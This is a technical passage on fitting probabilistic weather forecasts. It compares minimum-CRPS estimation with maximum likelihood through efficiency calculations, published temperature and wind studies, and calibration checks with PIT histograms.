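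In short records, the CRPS estimate also depends less than the maximum likelihood estimate on how many large errors happen to occur. If two of 100 errors come from the wide component, the expected conditions give σ = 1.03 for the CRPS and 1.2 for maximum likelihood. If eight do, the values are 1.13 and 1.7.

### The total variance is no longer right

The CRPS fit has a variance of 1.16, while the true variance of all the errors is 2.2. This may not matter for a single forecast, because the intervals most people use are nearly right. It matters when errors are summed, as in the example of the electricity company with 100 towns. A forecaster who used σ = 1.08 for each town would get nominal 90% intervals for total demand that cover only 77% of outcomes.

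A forecaster therefore cannot treat σ from a CRPS fit as an estimate of the standard deviation unless the Gaussian shape is right. With heavy-tailed errors, σ is usually too low. Student's t distribution, a common model for such errors, has heavier tails when its degrees of freedom parameter is lower. Livieri and Palmari calculate that with six degrees of freedom, the variance from a Gaussian CRPS fit is about 83% of the true variance, and with three it is about 52%.

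With thin-tailed errors, the direction reverses. Suppose the errors are uniform, with every value between −√3 and √3 equally likely, so that their variance is 1. The condition on exp(−z²/2) gives σ = 1.11 and a variance of 1.23. The CRPS fit therefore overstates the total variance by 23%, while maximum likelihood gives the correct value.

### The cost when the Gaussian is correct

Limiting the influence of large errors also discards information when the errors are Gaussian. Efficiency measures this loss as the variance of the best possible estimator divided by the variance of the one used. When the Gaussian model is correct, maximum likelihood is the best estimator in large samples.

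An estimator's variance in a large sample is its average squared influence divided by n. For the centre, the influence under the CRPS is √π σ[2Φ(z) − 1]. The term in brackets is uniform between −1 and 1, so its average square is 1/3, and the average squared influence is πσ²/3. Under maximum likelihood it is σ². The efficiency is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi\sigma^2/3}=\frac3\pi\approx95\% .$$

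For σ, it helps to write the influence as σ(2 − 2√2 exp(−z²/2)) before squaring it. The averages of exp(−z²/2) and exp(−z²) are 1/√2 and 1/√3, so

$$\mathrm E\bigl[\mathrm{IF}^2\bigr]=\sigma^2\Bigl(4-\frac{8\sqrt2}{\sqrt2}+\frac{8}{\sqrt3}\Bigr)=\sigma^2\Bigl(\frac{8}{\sqrt3}-4\Bigr)\approx0.619\,\sigma^2 .$$

With n errors, the variance of the estimate of σ is approximately 0.619σ²/n under the CRPS and 0.5σ²/n under maximum likelihood, so the efficiency of the CRPS fit is 0.5/0.619, or 81%. Livieri and Palmari report the same figure. A CRPS fit needs about 124 errors to estimate σ as precisely as maximum likelihood does with 100. With 100 errors each, the standard error of σ is 7.9% of its value under the CRPS and 7.1% under maximum likelihood.

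That difference is hard to see in practice. Jordan and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of 500 values from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 2, and fitted each sample by both methods. The estimates had very similar distributions, though those of σ varied slightly less under maximum likelihood. This is consistent with the formulas, which give standard errors for σ of 0.070 for the CRPS and 0.063 for maximum likelihood. Gebetsberger and colleagues also found maximum likelihood slightly more efficient when they fitted logistic forecasts to logistic errors.

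Moderately heavy tails are enough to reverse the ranking. Livieri and Palmari compare both Gaussian fits with the best estimator based on the true shape, after correcting for the different values of σ to which the fits converge. The last column gives the ratio of the uncorrected CRPS variance to the true variance.

| True errors | Efficiency for σ, maximum likelihood | Efficiency for σ, CRPS | CRPS variance / true variance |
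|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 100% | 81% | 1.00 |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 87% | 91% | 0.91 |
| Student's t, 6 degrees of freedom | 60% | 95% | 0.83 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 40% | 97% | 0.78 |

The CRPS fit thus precisely estimates a quantity other than the standard deviation. This also happens in the contaminated-normal example, where the large-sample formula with 100 errors gives a standard error for σ of about 9% of its value under the CRPS and 22% under maximum likelihood.

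The 81% efficiency applies to the scale of a Gaussian, and efficiency can be much lower for other models. In *CRPS M-estimation for max-stable models*, Yuen and Stoev (2013) fitted models of joint extremes, such as the highest rainfall at several stations. They describe the CRPS estimator as about half as efficient as maximum likelihood for a model with five variables and two parameters, but their standard deviations imply a larger loss. With 100 observations, the estimates of the scale parameter had a standard deviation of 0.519 under the CRPS and 0.319 under maximum likelihood. Squaring the ratio gives an efficiency of 38%. The other parameter and sample size give efficiencies between 28% and 40%.

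These results do not apply directly to a temperature forecast. Yuen and Stoev used a multivariate version of the CRPS with a weight chosen partly for mathematical convenience, and they suggest that a better weight could reduce the loss of efficiency. They turned to the CRPS because many such models have a manageable cumulative distribution function but no usable likelihood, in which case an inefficient estimator may be better than none.

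### When the scale varies from case to case

For a nonhomogeneous regression with the scale equation log σᵢ = γ₀ + γ₁xᵢ, minimum CRPS estimation requires

$$\sum_i\sigma_i\Bigl[\varphi(z_i)-\frac1{2\sqrt\pi}\Bigr]=0,\qquad \sum_i x_i\,\sigma_i\Bigl[\varphi(z_i)-\frac1{2\sqrt\pi}\Bigr]=0 .$$

The factor σᵢ appears here, but not in the maximum likelihood conditions, because the CRPS is in the units of the data. Days with wider forecasts therefore have more weight in the scale equation. A day with σ = 2 counts twice as much as a day with σ = 1 and the same z.

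An outlier can still distort the equation for σ, but less than under maximum likelihood. The earlier example had 25 days of low ensemble spread, 50 middling days and 25 days of high spread, with correct σ values of 0.5, 1 and 2 and otherwise Gaussian errors. Changing one error on a high-spread day to z = 6 multiplies the fitted σ by 1.08 on high-spread days, 1.02 on middling days and 0.96 on low-spread days, compared with 1.41, 1.13 and 0.91 under maximum likelihood. Nominal 90% intervals then cover 92% of outcomes on high-spread days and 89% on low-spread days, instead of 98% and 86%.

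When the model is correct, this weighting makes the CRPS estimates less efficient. Maximum likelihood weights every day's information about relative width equally, while the CRPS gives most weight to the wide days. For the three groups above, the efficiency for the intercept γ₀, with the slope known, falls from 81% to 65%. The efficiency for a constant shift in all the centres falls from 95% to 77%, because the CRPS gives too little weight to the more precise days. These losses grow as σ varies more.

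### Computing the fit

With a known centre and one constant σ, a forecaster can solve the condition for σ by trial and error, because the average of exp(−y²/2σ²) rises steadily with σ and passes 0.707 only once (unless most of the errors are exactly zero). This shortcut doesn't work for a regression, where the usual procedure is to minimise the average CRPS over past data numerically with respect to all the coefficients.

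Gneiting and colleagues minimised the CRPS with the Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno (BFGS) algorithm, a standard optimiser that uses the slope of the function and builds up an estimate of its curvature. To keep their variance, c + dS², from becoming negative, they replaced d with δ² and searched over δ, which can take any value. The parameter c caused no difficulty in practice. The logarithmic equation for σ avoids the problem because the exponential of any number is positive.

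The optimiser also needs starting values. Gneiting and colleagues usually got good solutions by starting from values that had worked before, but they warn that the algorithm may not reach the global minimum and that the solution can depend on the starting values. A sensible check is to run the optimiser from several starting points, including the maximum likelihood estimates, and keep the solution with the lowest average CRPS.

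The scoringRules package for R, by Jordan and colleagues, has closed formulas for the CRPS of many families, including the logistic, Student's t, gamma and log-normal distributions, which saves most of the algebra. It also supplies first and second derivatives for the Gaussian, logistic and Student's t families. For the others, R's general optimiser can approximate the derivatives numerically. The crch package, which Gebetsberger and colleagues used, fits nonhomogeneous regressions by maximum likelihood or by minimising the CRPS.

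Even when the CRPS has a closed formula, the data may determine some parameters poorly. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) fits the generalised extreme value distribution, a standard model for maxima, to peak winds by maximum likelihood and by minimising the CRPS. This distribution has a centre, a scale and a shape parameter that controls its tail. Near the best fit, the CRPS changes less sharply with the shape parameter than the likelihood does. This is to be expected, because the CRPS limits the influence of extreme outcomes, which carry much of the information about the tail.

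### Forecasts available only as samples

Some models produce a set of simulated values x₁, …, x_M instead of a formula for the distribution. The CRPS then comes from averages of distances:

$$\frac1M\sum_{k}|x_k-y|\;-\;\frac12\Bigl(\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{k,\,l}|x_k-x_l|\Bigr),$$

where k and l each run from 1 to M.

The sum over all pairs is slow to compute for large samples. Jordan and colleagues use an equivalent formula based on the sorted values, which reduces the number of operations for a sample of size M from order M² to order M log M. For the log score, a forecaster first has to estimate a density by smoothing the simulated values, and the score can depend heavily on the amount of smoothing when the outcome lies in the tail.

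With few simulated values, the formula above gives too high a score on average. The sum over pairs includes M terms with k = l, where the distance is zero, so it understates the average distance between two independent draws. Replacing M² by M(M − 1) corrects this. Zamo and Naveau (2017), in *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information*, show that several estimators in the literature reduce to these two versions. When the forecast distribution is correct, the uncorrected score is too high on average by a fraction 1/M, which is 10% with ten values and 2% with fifty.

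The error also makes the fitted spread too small, because it grows in proportion to σ and so penalises wide forecasts. If the forecaster draws M random values from a Gaussian forecast and minimises the uncorrected score, the average of exp(−z²/2) at the minimum is (1 − 1/M)/√2 instead of 1/√2. For errors from N(0, 1), the fitted σ is 0.83 with ten values and 0.96 with fifty. With ten values, the nominal 90% interval covers only 83% of outcomes, even though the Gaussian shape is correct and the data contain no outliers.

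Zamo and Naveau recommend the corrected formula for random samples when the aim is to score the underlying distribution, and the uncorrected formula when the aim is to score the ensemble itself at its actual size. If the forecaster can calculate quantiles, they recommend using M quantiles at the levels 0.5/M, 1.5/M and so on up to (M − 0.5)/M, with the uncorrected formula. In their simulations, this was much more accurate than random sampling, even with fewer than ten quantiles.

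## How far the two fits differ on weather data

In the contaminated-normal example, σ is 37% larger under maximum likelihood than under minimum CRPS estimation. The gap was smaller in published comparisons on weather data. Maximum likelihood gave forecasts of pressure, temperature and peak wind that were 4 to 9% wider, and the average scores differed by about 1% or less.

### The Pacific Northwest in spring 2000

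The rule of thumb that maximum likelihood makes weather forecasts too wide comes from a test that Gneiting and colleagues published in 2005. They forecast temperature and sea-level pressure 48 hours ahead over the northwestern United States and British Columbia, using a five-member ensemble from the University of Washington. For each forecast, they fitted a Gaussian nonhomogeneous regression to the most recent 40 days of data. The test covered 39 days between 24 April and 30 June 2000.

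They checked the width with two-thirds intervals because the range of a five-member ensemble is a two-thirds interval. If the outcome is equally likely to take any rank among the six values (the five members and the outcome itself), it falls between the lowest and highest members four times in six.

| Variable and fit | Coverage (should be 66.7%) | Average width | CRPS | Log score | Root-mean-square error |
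|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (K), maximum likelihood | 72.7% | 5.92 | 1.615 | 2.490 | 2.917 |
| Temperature (K), CRPS | 68.6% | 5.43 | 1.606 | 2.487 | 2.907 |
| Pressure (mb), maximum likelihood | 68.1% | 4.92 | 1.394 | 2.327 | 2.489 |
| Pressure (mb), CRPS | 65.9% | 4.71 | 1.393 | 2.326 | 2.484 |

For temperature, the maximum likelihood intervals covered six percentage points more outcomes than they should have, and the CRPS intervals two points more. For pressure, the maximum likelihood intervals covered 1.4 points too many and the CRPS intervals 0.8 points too few, so the two fits hardly differed in calibration.

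Switching from maximum likelihood to minimum CRPS estimation lowered the average CRPS by only 0.6% for temperature and by less than 0.1% for pressure. By comparison, the regression itself lowered the temperature CRPS by 22%, from 2.07 for the raw ensemble to 1.61. Gneiting and colleagues still concluded that minimum CRPS estimation "clearly performed better", because its forecasts were sharper and better calibrated. The temperature coverage supports that conclusion.

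The CRPS fit also had a marginally better log score. Maximum likelihood is certain to have the lowest log score only on the training data, and these scores come from later days. For temperature, the advantage probably comes mostly from the CRPS fit's slightly better centres rather than its width. The better centres reduced the mean squared error, which lowers the log score by about 0.003, and that accounts for the whole difference.

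The widths also let us estimate how much of the excess coverage comes from the wrong shape. Dividing a two-thirds interval's width by 1.93 gives σ. For temperature, the average σ was 3.06 under maximum likelihood and 2.80 under the CRPS, while the root-mean-square error was about 2.91. The maximum likelihood forecasts therefore overstated even the total variance on the test days. Maximum likelihood matches the average squared error of the training data, so this probably happened because errors were smaller in the test period than in the preceding weeks.

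If the errors were Gaussian, a σ that is 5% too large would raise the coverage of a two-thirds interval from 66.7% to about 69%. The remaining rise, to 72.7%, suggests that the errors were more concentrated near the centre than Gaussian errors would be. The CRPS fit's good coverage may therefore be partly luck, because its lower σ offset the fall in the size of the errors.

The ratio of the mean absolute error to the root-mean-square error also indicates the shape of the error distribution. It is 0.80 for a Gaussian and 0.76 for a logistic distribution, and it was 0.79 for pressure and 0.77 for temperature. These values are consistent with temperature having the heavier tails and the larger gap between the fits. However, mixing days of large and small errors would also lower the ratio, even if each day's errors were Gaussian. Gneiting and colleagues described the error distributions of both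 variables as approximately Gaussian.

The amount of training data also affects the width of the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues tried training windows of 19 to 62 days for pressure. The average width generally rose with the length of the window, and windows shorter than 30 days seemed to give forecasts that were too narrow. A comparison of the two scores may therefore give a somewhat different result with a different window length.

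The test has many observations, but few are independent because neighbouring stations share the same weather. The full dataset has 56,489 temperature readings over 102 days, or about 550 a day. The test's 39 days, all from one region and one season, cannot establish a general rule, especially when the scores differ only in the third decimal place.

### Eleven stations in central Europe

Gebetsberger and colleagues ran a larger test in 2018 that varied the assumed distribution as well as the score. They used temperatures from 11 stations in Austria, Germany, Italy and Switzerland between 2011 and 2016. The predictors came from the 50-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), with forecasts from 6 to 96 hours ahead in three-hour steps. They fitted a separate regression for each station and lead time, 311 in total, with about 1,900 forecasts each.

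They fitted each regression by both methods, assuming first a Gaussian, then a logistic and then a Student's t distribution, whose degrees of freedom they estimated from the data. They tested the forecasts with tenfold cross-validation, splitting the days at random into ten parts, forecasting each part with coefficients from the other nine, and pooling the results. Because every part contains days from all years and seasons, the training and test errors should have about the same typical size. A seasonal change like the one that probably affected the 2005 test therefore cannot explain the differences here.

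At the one Alpine station examined in detail, Gaussian forecasts fitted by CRPS had narrower 90% intervals than those fitted by maximum likelihood at every lead time. At some lead times, the maximum likelihood intervals covered more than 90% of outcomes and the CRPS intervals covered less than 90%. The intervals meant to cover two-thirds of outcomes were further from their stated coverage, particularly under maximum likelihood.

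In the forecasts for 24 hours ahead, too many outcomes fell near the centre of the forecast distribution under both methods. This excess was larger under maximum likelihood, but more outcomes fell in the outermost parts of the distribution under the CRPS fit. When Gebetsberger and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a Student's t, the two fits had almost the same width and coverage at this station, and both were much better calibrated.

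Heavier tails also helped at most of the other stations and lead times. The table gives the share of the 311 regressions in which each distribution scored better than a Gaussian fitted by the same method.

| Distribution and fit | Better CRPS than the Gaussian | Better log score than the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, maximum likelihood | 76% | 82% |
| Logistic, CRPS | 59% | 84% |
| Student's t, maximum likelihood | 86% | 97% |
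| Student's t, CRPS | 80% | 93% |

The improvements are more common on the log score than on the CRPS, which penalises a tail that is too light less heavily. Improvements on the CRPS are more common under maximum likelihood than under the CRPS fit. This would be expected if the CRPS fit had already corrected some of the Gaussian's excess width in the middle, leaving less for the new shape to improve. The 311 cases are not independent, because many come from the same station at neighbouring lead times.

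The estimated degrees of freedom roughly indicate how heavy the tails were. The median over stations and lead times was about 9 under maximum likelihood and 11 under the CRPS. The middle half of the maximum likelihood estimates ran from 6 to 14. At the Alpine station, the tails were heaviest at night.

When a Gaussian is fitted to Student's t errors with 10 degrees of freedom, the CRPS variance is in theory 91% of the true variance, which makes the maximum likelihood σ about 5% larger than the CRPS σ. With 6 degrees of freedom the gap is about 10%. Gaps of 4 to 9%, like those in the Pacific Northwest, are about what one should expect from temperature errors with moderately heavy tails.

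The more flexible Student's t distribution was not always the best calibrated. For forecasts 18 hours ahead, pooled over the stations, the logistic distribution was nearly perfectly calibrated, while too few outcomes fell in the tails of the Student's t. Gebetsberger and colleagues suggest that using one value for the degrees of freedom all year may be too simple.

Each fit had the better average on the score it had minimised, which was the CRPS for the CRPS fits and the log score for the maximum likelihood fits. Comparing forecasts only by the CRPS will therefore tend to favour the CRPS fit, even if its forecasts are no more useful.

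### A simulation with logistic errors

The true values being estimated are unknown in real data, so Gebetsberger and colleagues also ran the simulation with logistic errors described earlier. They based it on the 24-hour forecasts at the Alpine station, with similar ensemble means and spreads, and a cold bias of 6.5°C.

Both methods recovered the coefficients for the forecast's centre with either a Gaussian or a logistic distribution. They also recovered the scale coefficients with the logistic distribution, but the two Gaussian fits gave different widths.

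The size of that gap follows from the conditions for σ. Logistic errors with scale 1 have a standard deviation of 1.81, which is also the maximum likelihood σ for a Gaussian in large samples. Solving the CRPS condition numerically gives σ = 1.70, so the maximum likelihood forecast is about 7% wider. The two values give the following coverage.

| Stated coverage | Maximum likelihood (σ = 1.81) | CRPS (σ = 1.70) |
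|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| 66.7% | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 88.5% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 97.5% |

The two-thirds row resembles the temperature results from the Pacific Northwest, where the coverage was 72.7% and 68.6%. But at 90%, maximum likelihood is closer to the stated coverage. The contaminated-normal example gave the opposite ranking at 90%, because its rare large errors inflate the variance much more. The better fit for a 90% interval therefore depends on the shape of the tails.

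More data does not close this gap. Gebetsberger and colleagues enlarged the simulated datasets from 5,000 cases to 10,000 and then 50,000. The differences between the two logistic fits faded, as expected when the assumed distribution is correct, but both Gaussian fits remained miscalibrated in different ways.

They also reversed the experiment by drawing the outcomes from a Gaussian and fitting a logistic distribution. The logistic forecasts were miscalibrated because their tails were too heavy, and the two methods again differed most in the tails. A heavier-tailed distribution is therefore not automatically safer, and the tails should match the data.

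### Two recommendations from similar evidence

Gneiting and colleagues recommended the CRPS because it is less sensitive to outliers and gave narrower, better calibrated forecasts in their test. Gebetsberger and colleagues found the same difference in width but declined to recommend either method in general. They attributed the difference to assuming the wrong distribution and advised changing the distribution first.

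Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of interval. The 2005 coverage figures are for two-thirds intervals, where the CRPS fit does well when errors have moderately heavy tails. The 2018 study also covered 90% intervals and the tails, where the CRPS fit can be too narrow. A forecaster who must keep a Gaussian and mainly needs good intervals in the middle of the distribution has reason to follow the 2005 advice. If the tails matter, or if changing the distribution is easy, the 2018 advice is better supported.

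When the distribution fits well, maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS estimation give similar forecasts, so the forecaster can choose maximum likelihood because it is slightly more efficient.

### Peak winds at Valkenburg

The gap can persist even when the assumed distribution has an adjustable tail. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir's *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* compares the two methods on daily peak winds at Valkenburg in the Netherlands, using 3,104 days between January 2001 and July 2009. The assumed distribution was the generalised extreme value distribution, whose shape parameter controls the tail. They predicted each year with a model fitted to the other years.

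The predictors were other measurements from the same station and day, including the mean wind, its variability and the heaviest rain. The test therefore measures how well the model describes peak winds when the rest of the day's weather is known, not how well it forecasts them in the usual sense.

The predictive distributions had an average standard deviation of 1.51 metres per second under maximum likelihood and 1.43 under the CRPS. A Bayesian version, which also allows for uncertainty about the parameters, averaged 1.48. All three were fairly well calibrated, but they underestimated the largest 1% of standardised errors. Those errors occurred on days with weak or moderate average winds, when a damaging gust was unlikely, so the researchers thought they mattered little in practice.

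Each method again scored slightly better on the measure it optimizes. For the model with the most predictors, the average CRPS was 0.79 for the CRPS fit and 0.80 for maximum likelihood, and the average log scores were 1.72 and 1.71. Resampling the days gave standard errors of 0.01 to 0.03 for these averages. These standard errors do not quite settle whether the differences are real, because both methods forecast the same days and the difference between their scores may vary less than either score alone.

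The CRPS fit was also slightly better at predicting whether the wind would exceed high thresholds. For 25 metres per second (storm force), its Brier score was 0.0039, compared with 0.0041 for maximum likelihood. The standard error was 0.0009, so this is weak evidence that the CRPS is better for extremes. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir nevertheless concluded that the CRPS fit was better in nearly all respects, though they noted that some differences were small.

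For the shape parameter, however, their CRPS estimates had clearly larger standard errors, and under both methods the estimates varied considerably depending on which year was missing. This uncertainty matters to a forecaster extrapolating to winds stronger than any in the record, because such forecasts depend heavily on the shape parameter. The good Brier score at 25 metres per second does not remove that concern.

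Numerical stability can determine the choice of fitting method before accuracy is considered. In *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting*, Lerch and Thorarinsdottir (2013) forecast daily maximum wind speed at 228 German stations up to three days ahead. They fitted a truncated normal distribution, a Gaussian cut off at zero, by minimising the CRPS. They fitted the generalised extreme value distribution by maximum likelihood because it was more stable than minimising the CRPS on their data.

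The two fits can also differ in computing time. *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (2015) combines a truncated normal with a log-normal distribution. The CRPS of this mixture has no closed formula, and minimising it numerically took a very long time, whereas the log score has a simple formula.

### Temperatures up to 15 days ahead

In *Skewed and Mixture of Gaussian Distributions for Ensemble Postprocessing*, Taillardat (2021) tested temperature forecasts at 2,056 stations in western Europe, from three hours to 15 days ahead. The data covered three years, and the predictors came from the ECMWF ensemble. Taillardat fitted separate coefficients for each station, lead time and season, using two years of data to forecast the third.

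The study used both methods to fit a Gaussian, a skew normal and a mixture of two Gaussians. The skew normal adds a parameter for asymmetry. In the mixture, one Gaussian is centred on the corrected ensemble mean and the other on the corrected control run, the ensemble member with unperturbed starting conditions.

Most of the maximum likelihood forecasts were very slightly too wide, especially at short lead times. The Gaussian forecasts fitted by the CRPS became too narrow as the lead time grew, until they were about as overconfident as the raw ensemble. The skew normal was clearly too narrow when fitted by the CRPS. When fitted by maximum likelihood, it also became narrower relative to its errors at longer lead times, so the choice of score does not fully explain the pattern.

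Taillardat also counted very bad forecasts, defined as those with a CRPS above 5°C. For both the Gaussian and the skew normal, maximum likelihood produced fewer of them than minimising the CRPS did, even though the count uses the CRPS. Minimising the average CRPS does not necessarily minimise the number of very large values, and a user harmed most by occasional large misses may prefer the wider forecast.

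However, the two methods differed in the limits on their coefficients. In the Gaussian maximum likelihood fit, the forecast variance could not fall below 0.2 plus three quarters of the ensemble variance. The CRPS fit required only that the coefficients not be negative. The stricter limits may have prevented the maximum likelihood fit from producing some of the narrow forecasts that the CRPS fit produced, so the study does not isolate the effect of the score.

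With the mixture of two Gaussians, the two fits had similar scores, and both did better than the single distributions, particularly from the sixth day onwards. Maximum likelihood was noticeably better on the log score only during the first three days. At the longest lead times, the CRPS fit beat the raw ensemble about 1% more often than the other mixture fits did. As at the 11 central European stations, the choice of score for fitting mattered less when the distribution suited the data.

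### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Weather forecasters still use both methods. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) describes maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS estimation as the usual choices for EMOS. Many studies choose one without testing the other. *COBASE* (2025), for example, fits a Gaussian to the latest 30 days of data by minimising the CRPS, but its main subject is the dependence between variables and locations.

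*Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (November 2026) compares the two methods directly, though outside meteorology. On simulated chaotic systems, neural networks that minimised the CRPS ranked significantly better than their maximum likelihood counterparts. The models and data are of a different kind, so this is weak evidence for how the two methods would differ in a temperature regression with a handful of coefficients.

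In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) call it well known that minimum CRPS estimation tends to give narrower forecasts than maximum likelihood. They did not repeat the comparison, but they tested how CRPS fits behave in the tail. They fitted truncated normal forecasts of wind speed three days ahead at 124 British stations, using data from April 2019 to December 2020, and tested them on the following 15 months.

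These forecasts looked well calibrated over all outcomes. Wessel and colleagues then examined only winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the strongest 2.5% in the training data. There the forecast tail was too light, so the most extreme speeds were given too little probability. The study did not include a maximum likelihood fit to the same data, so we cannot tell how much of this came from the CRPS and how much from the truncated normal shape. Still, forecasts that are well calibrated overall can be wrong in the part of the distribution that matters most for storm warnings.

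## Checking the assumed shape and changing it

A forecaster can test the assumed shape by comparing the maximum likelihood and CRPS fits, plotting where outcomes fall within their forecast distributions, or measuring coverage at several levels. If the shape is wrong, a better distribution can make maximum likelihood far less sensitive to outliers.

### The gap between the two fits

When the assumed distribution is right, maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS estimate the same σ, so the easiest check is to fit the forecast both ways and compare the estimates. Zeileis's *Minimum CRPS vs. maximum likelihood* describes how to do this in the crch package by changing one setting.

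Some gap will arise by chance. For independent Gaussian errors with one σ, its likely size follows from the influence functions. The average squared influence on σ is 0.5σ² under maximum likelihood and 0.619σ² under the CRPS. The average product of the two influences is also 0.5σ², because both fits respond to the same errors. The variance of the gap is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\sigma_{\mathrm{ML}}-\hat\sigma_{\mathrm{CRPS}})\approx(0.5+0.619-2\times0.5)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}=0.119\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

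and its standard error is 0.345σ/√n. That is 3.4% of σ with 100 errors and 1.1% with 1,000. Logistic errors make the maximum likelihood σ about 7% larger than the CRPS σ. A gap of that size is about two standard errors with 100 errors, which is borderline, and about six with 1,000.

The formula doesn't apply to a regression with several coefficients. In that case, the forecaster can simulate outcomes from the fitted Gaussian forecasts, refit the model to them by maximum likelihood and by minimum CRPS, and repeat this a few hundred times to see what gaps between the two fits arise by chance when the Gaussian is correct. If neighbouring stations share the same weather, the simulated outcomes need the same dependence between stations, or the simulated gaps will be too small.

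A large gap between the maximum likelihood and CRPS estimates can also come from the scale equation. Suppose every day's errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on half the days and 1.5 on the other half, and the forecaster uses one σ for all of them. Maximum likelihood then estimates σ as 1.12 and minimizing the CRPS gives 0.94, a gap of 19%. The forecaster needs a predictor that separates the two kinds of day. The pooled errors have heavy tails, but switching to a heavier-tailed distribution would still leave the forecasts too wide on days when the standard deviation is 0.5.

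A small gap between the two fits also doesn't prove that the assumed shape is right. If 97% of errors are spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5 and 3% come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 3, the two fits give σ = 1.00 and 0.99. The flat centre and the heavy tails have opposite effects on the gap, which nearly cancel. But the 50% interval covers only about 44% of outcomes.

### The PIT histogram

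The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome:

$$u_i=F_i(y_i).$$

For a Gaussian forecast this is Φ(z). An outcome at the forecast median has u = 0.5, and one at the upper end of the 90% interval has u = 0.95. If F is the true distribution and is continuous, the outcome lies at or below the forecast's p-quantile with probability p, so u is at most p with probability p. The values of u are then uniform between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat apart from sampling noise. Because u accounts for each day's centre and scale, the forecaster can pool days with wide and narrow forecasts in one plot.

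Gneiting and colleagues suggested in 2007 that 10 or 20 bins are usually enough, and described the basic patterns. A hump in the middle means the forecasts are too wide, a U shape often means they are too narrow, and a slope means they are biased. With 20 bins, the same plot also shows coverage, because the 10 central bins contain the outcomes inside the 50% interval and the 18 central bins contain those inside the 90% interval.

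A Gaussian fitted to heavy-tailed errors puts too little probability near the centre and in the far tails, and too much in between. More outcomes than expected therefore fall in the middle and at both ends of the histogram, which gives it a W shape. If the assumed tails are too heavy, the excess falls between the centre and the ends, which gives an M shape. Gebetsberger and colleagues found both shapes in their simulations and in their temperature forecasts.

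The table gives the large-sample heights of bins that each hold 5% of the forecast probability. A flat histogram has a height of 1 everywhere. The Laplace rows are for an example below.

| True errors and fitted forecast | Outermost bins | Next bins in | Two central bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic errors, Gaussian by maximum likelihood | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| Logistic errors, Gaussian by CRPS | 1.15 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
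| Gaussian errors, Laplace by maximum likelihood | 0.66 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian errors, Laplace by CRPS | 0.55 | 1.24 | 0.70 |

Wide bins can hide the raised ends of a W-shaped histogram. In the contaminated-normal example, the maximum likelihood fit gives heights of 0.45 in the outermost bins, 0.44 in the next and 1.42 in the centre, so the histogram looks like a hump. If the outermost 1% at each end had its own bin, that bin's height would be 1.25. A forecaster who cares about extremes should split the end bins.

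### How much unevenness is too much

A consistency band shows the range of bin heights that calibrated forecasts would usually produce. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) calculates a 95% range for each bin from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the number of forecasts divided by the number of bins. With 1,900 forecasts and 20 bins, the mean is 95 and the range is about 76 to 115, or heights of about 0.80 to 1.21 relative to the mean. Even calibrated forecasts will have about one bin in 20 outside this range, so a consistent pattern across bins is stronger evidence of miscalibration than a single bin outside it.

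By this standard, the W shape from logistic errors is hard to detect. Under maximum likelihood, its lowest bins, at 0.82, would on average fall just inside the band. If the forecaster suspects a symmetric fault, adding each bin to its mirror image helps, because it doubles the expected count to 190 and narrows the band to about 0.87 to 1.13.

*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) also uses several formal tests of uniformity, including Pearson's χ² test on the bin counts and the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to departures near 0 and 1 and so is suited to detecting wrong tails. With 1,000 logistic errors and a Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood, the χ² test on 20 bins would miss the wrong shape about half the time at the usual 5% level. The gap between the two fits is a much more sensitive check in this case because it responds mainly to one kind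 of departure. The histogram can still reveal faults that the gap misses, such as the flat centre in the example with 97% evenly spread errors.

The histogram should use data that played no part in the fit. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, explain that fitting to an observation pulls the forecast towards it, which moves its PIT value towards one half. The forecasts then look wider relative to their errors than they will be in use. Leaving out one observation at a time and refitting removes this pull. However, the refitted models share nearly all their data, so the PIT values are dependent and their histogram varies less than it would if they were independent. A standard band, which assumes independence, is therefore too wide and may hide a real fault.

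Shared weather has the opposite effect. If the forecasts for 50 stations miss the same cold front, 50 outcomes land near the same end of the histogram, and the counts vary far more than the band allows. Gneiting and colleagues warn that such dependence often hinders formal tests. One remedy is to build the band by resampling whole days.

A short training record can make the ends of the histogram rise even when the assumed error distribution is correct. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, and the forecaster estimates the centre and σ from 20 independent past errors and treats the estimates as exact. The nominal 90% interval will cover only about 87% of new outcomes, because the forecast ignores the uncertainty in both estimates. The forecast that allows for it is a Student's t.

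A flat histogram can also hide faults that cancel out. Gneiting and colleagues analyse an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which each day's outcome is drawn from N(μ, 1) and one of three forecasters, chosen at random, issues the forecast. The first forecaster's distribution is always centred half a unit too high, the second's is centred half a unit too low, and the third's has the right centre but a variance of 1.69. Every forecast is wrong, yet the cumulative distribution of the pooled PIT values never departs from uniformity by more than 0.0032. Separate histograms for each forecaster would show the faults. In a weather application, the forecaster can split the data by season, time of day, lead time and forecast σ. Splitting by σ is particularly useful for telling a wrong tail from a wrong scale equation, because a wrong scale equation tends to miscalibrate wide and narrow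 forecasts in different ways.

### When the assumed tails are too heavy

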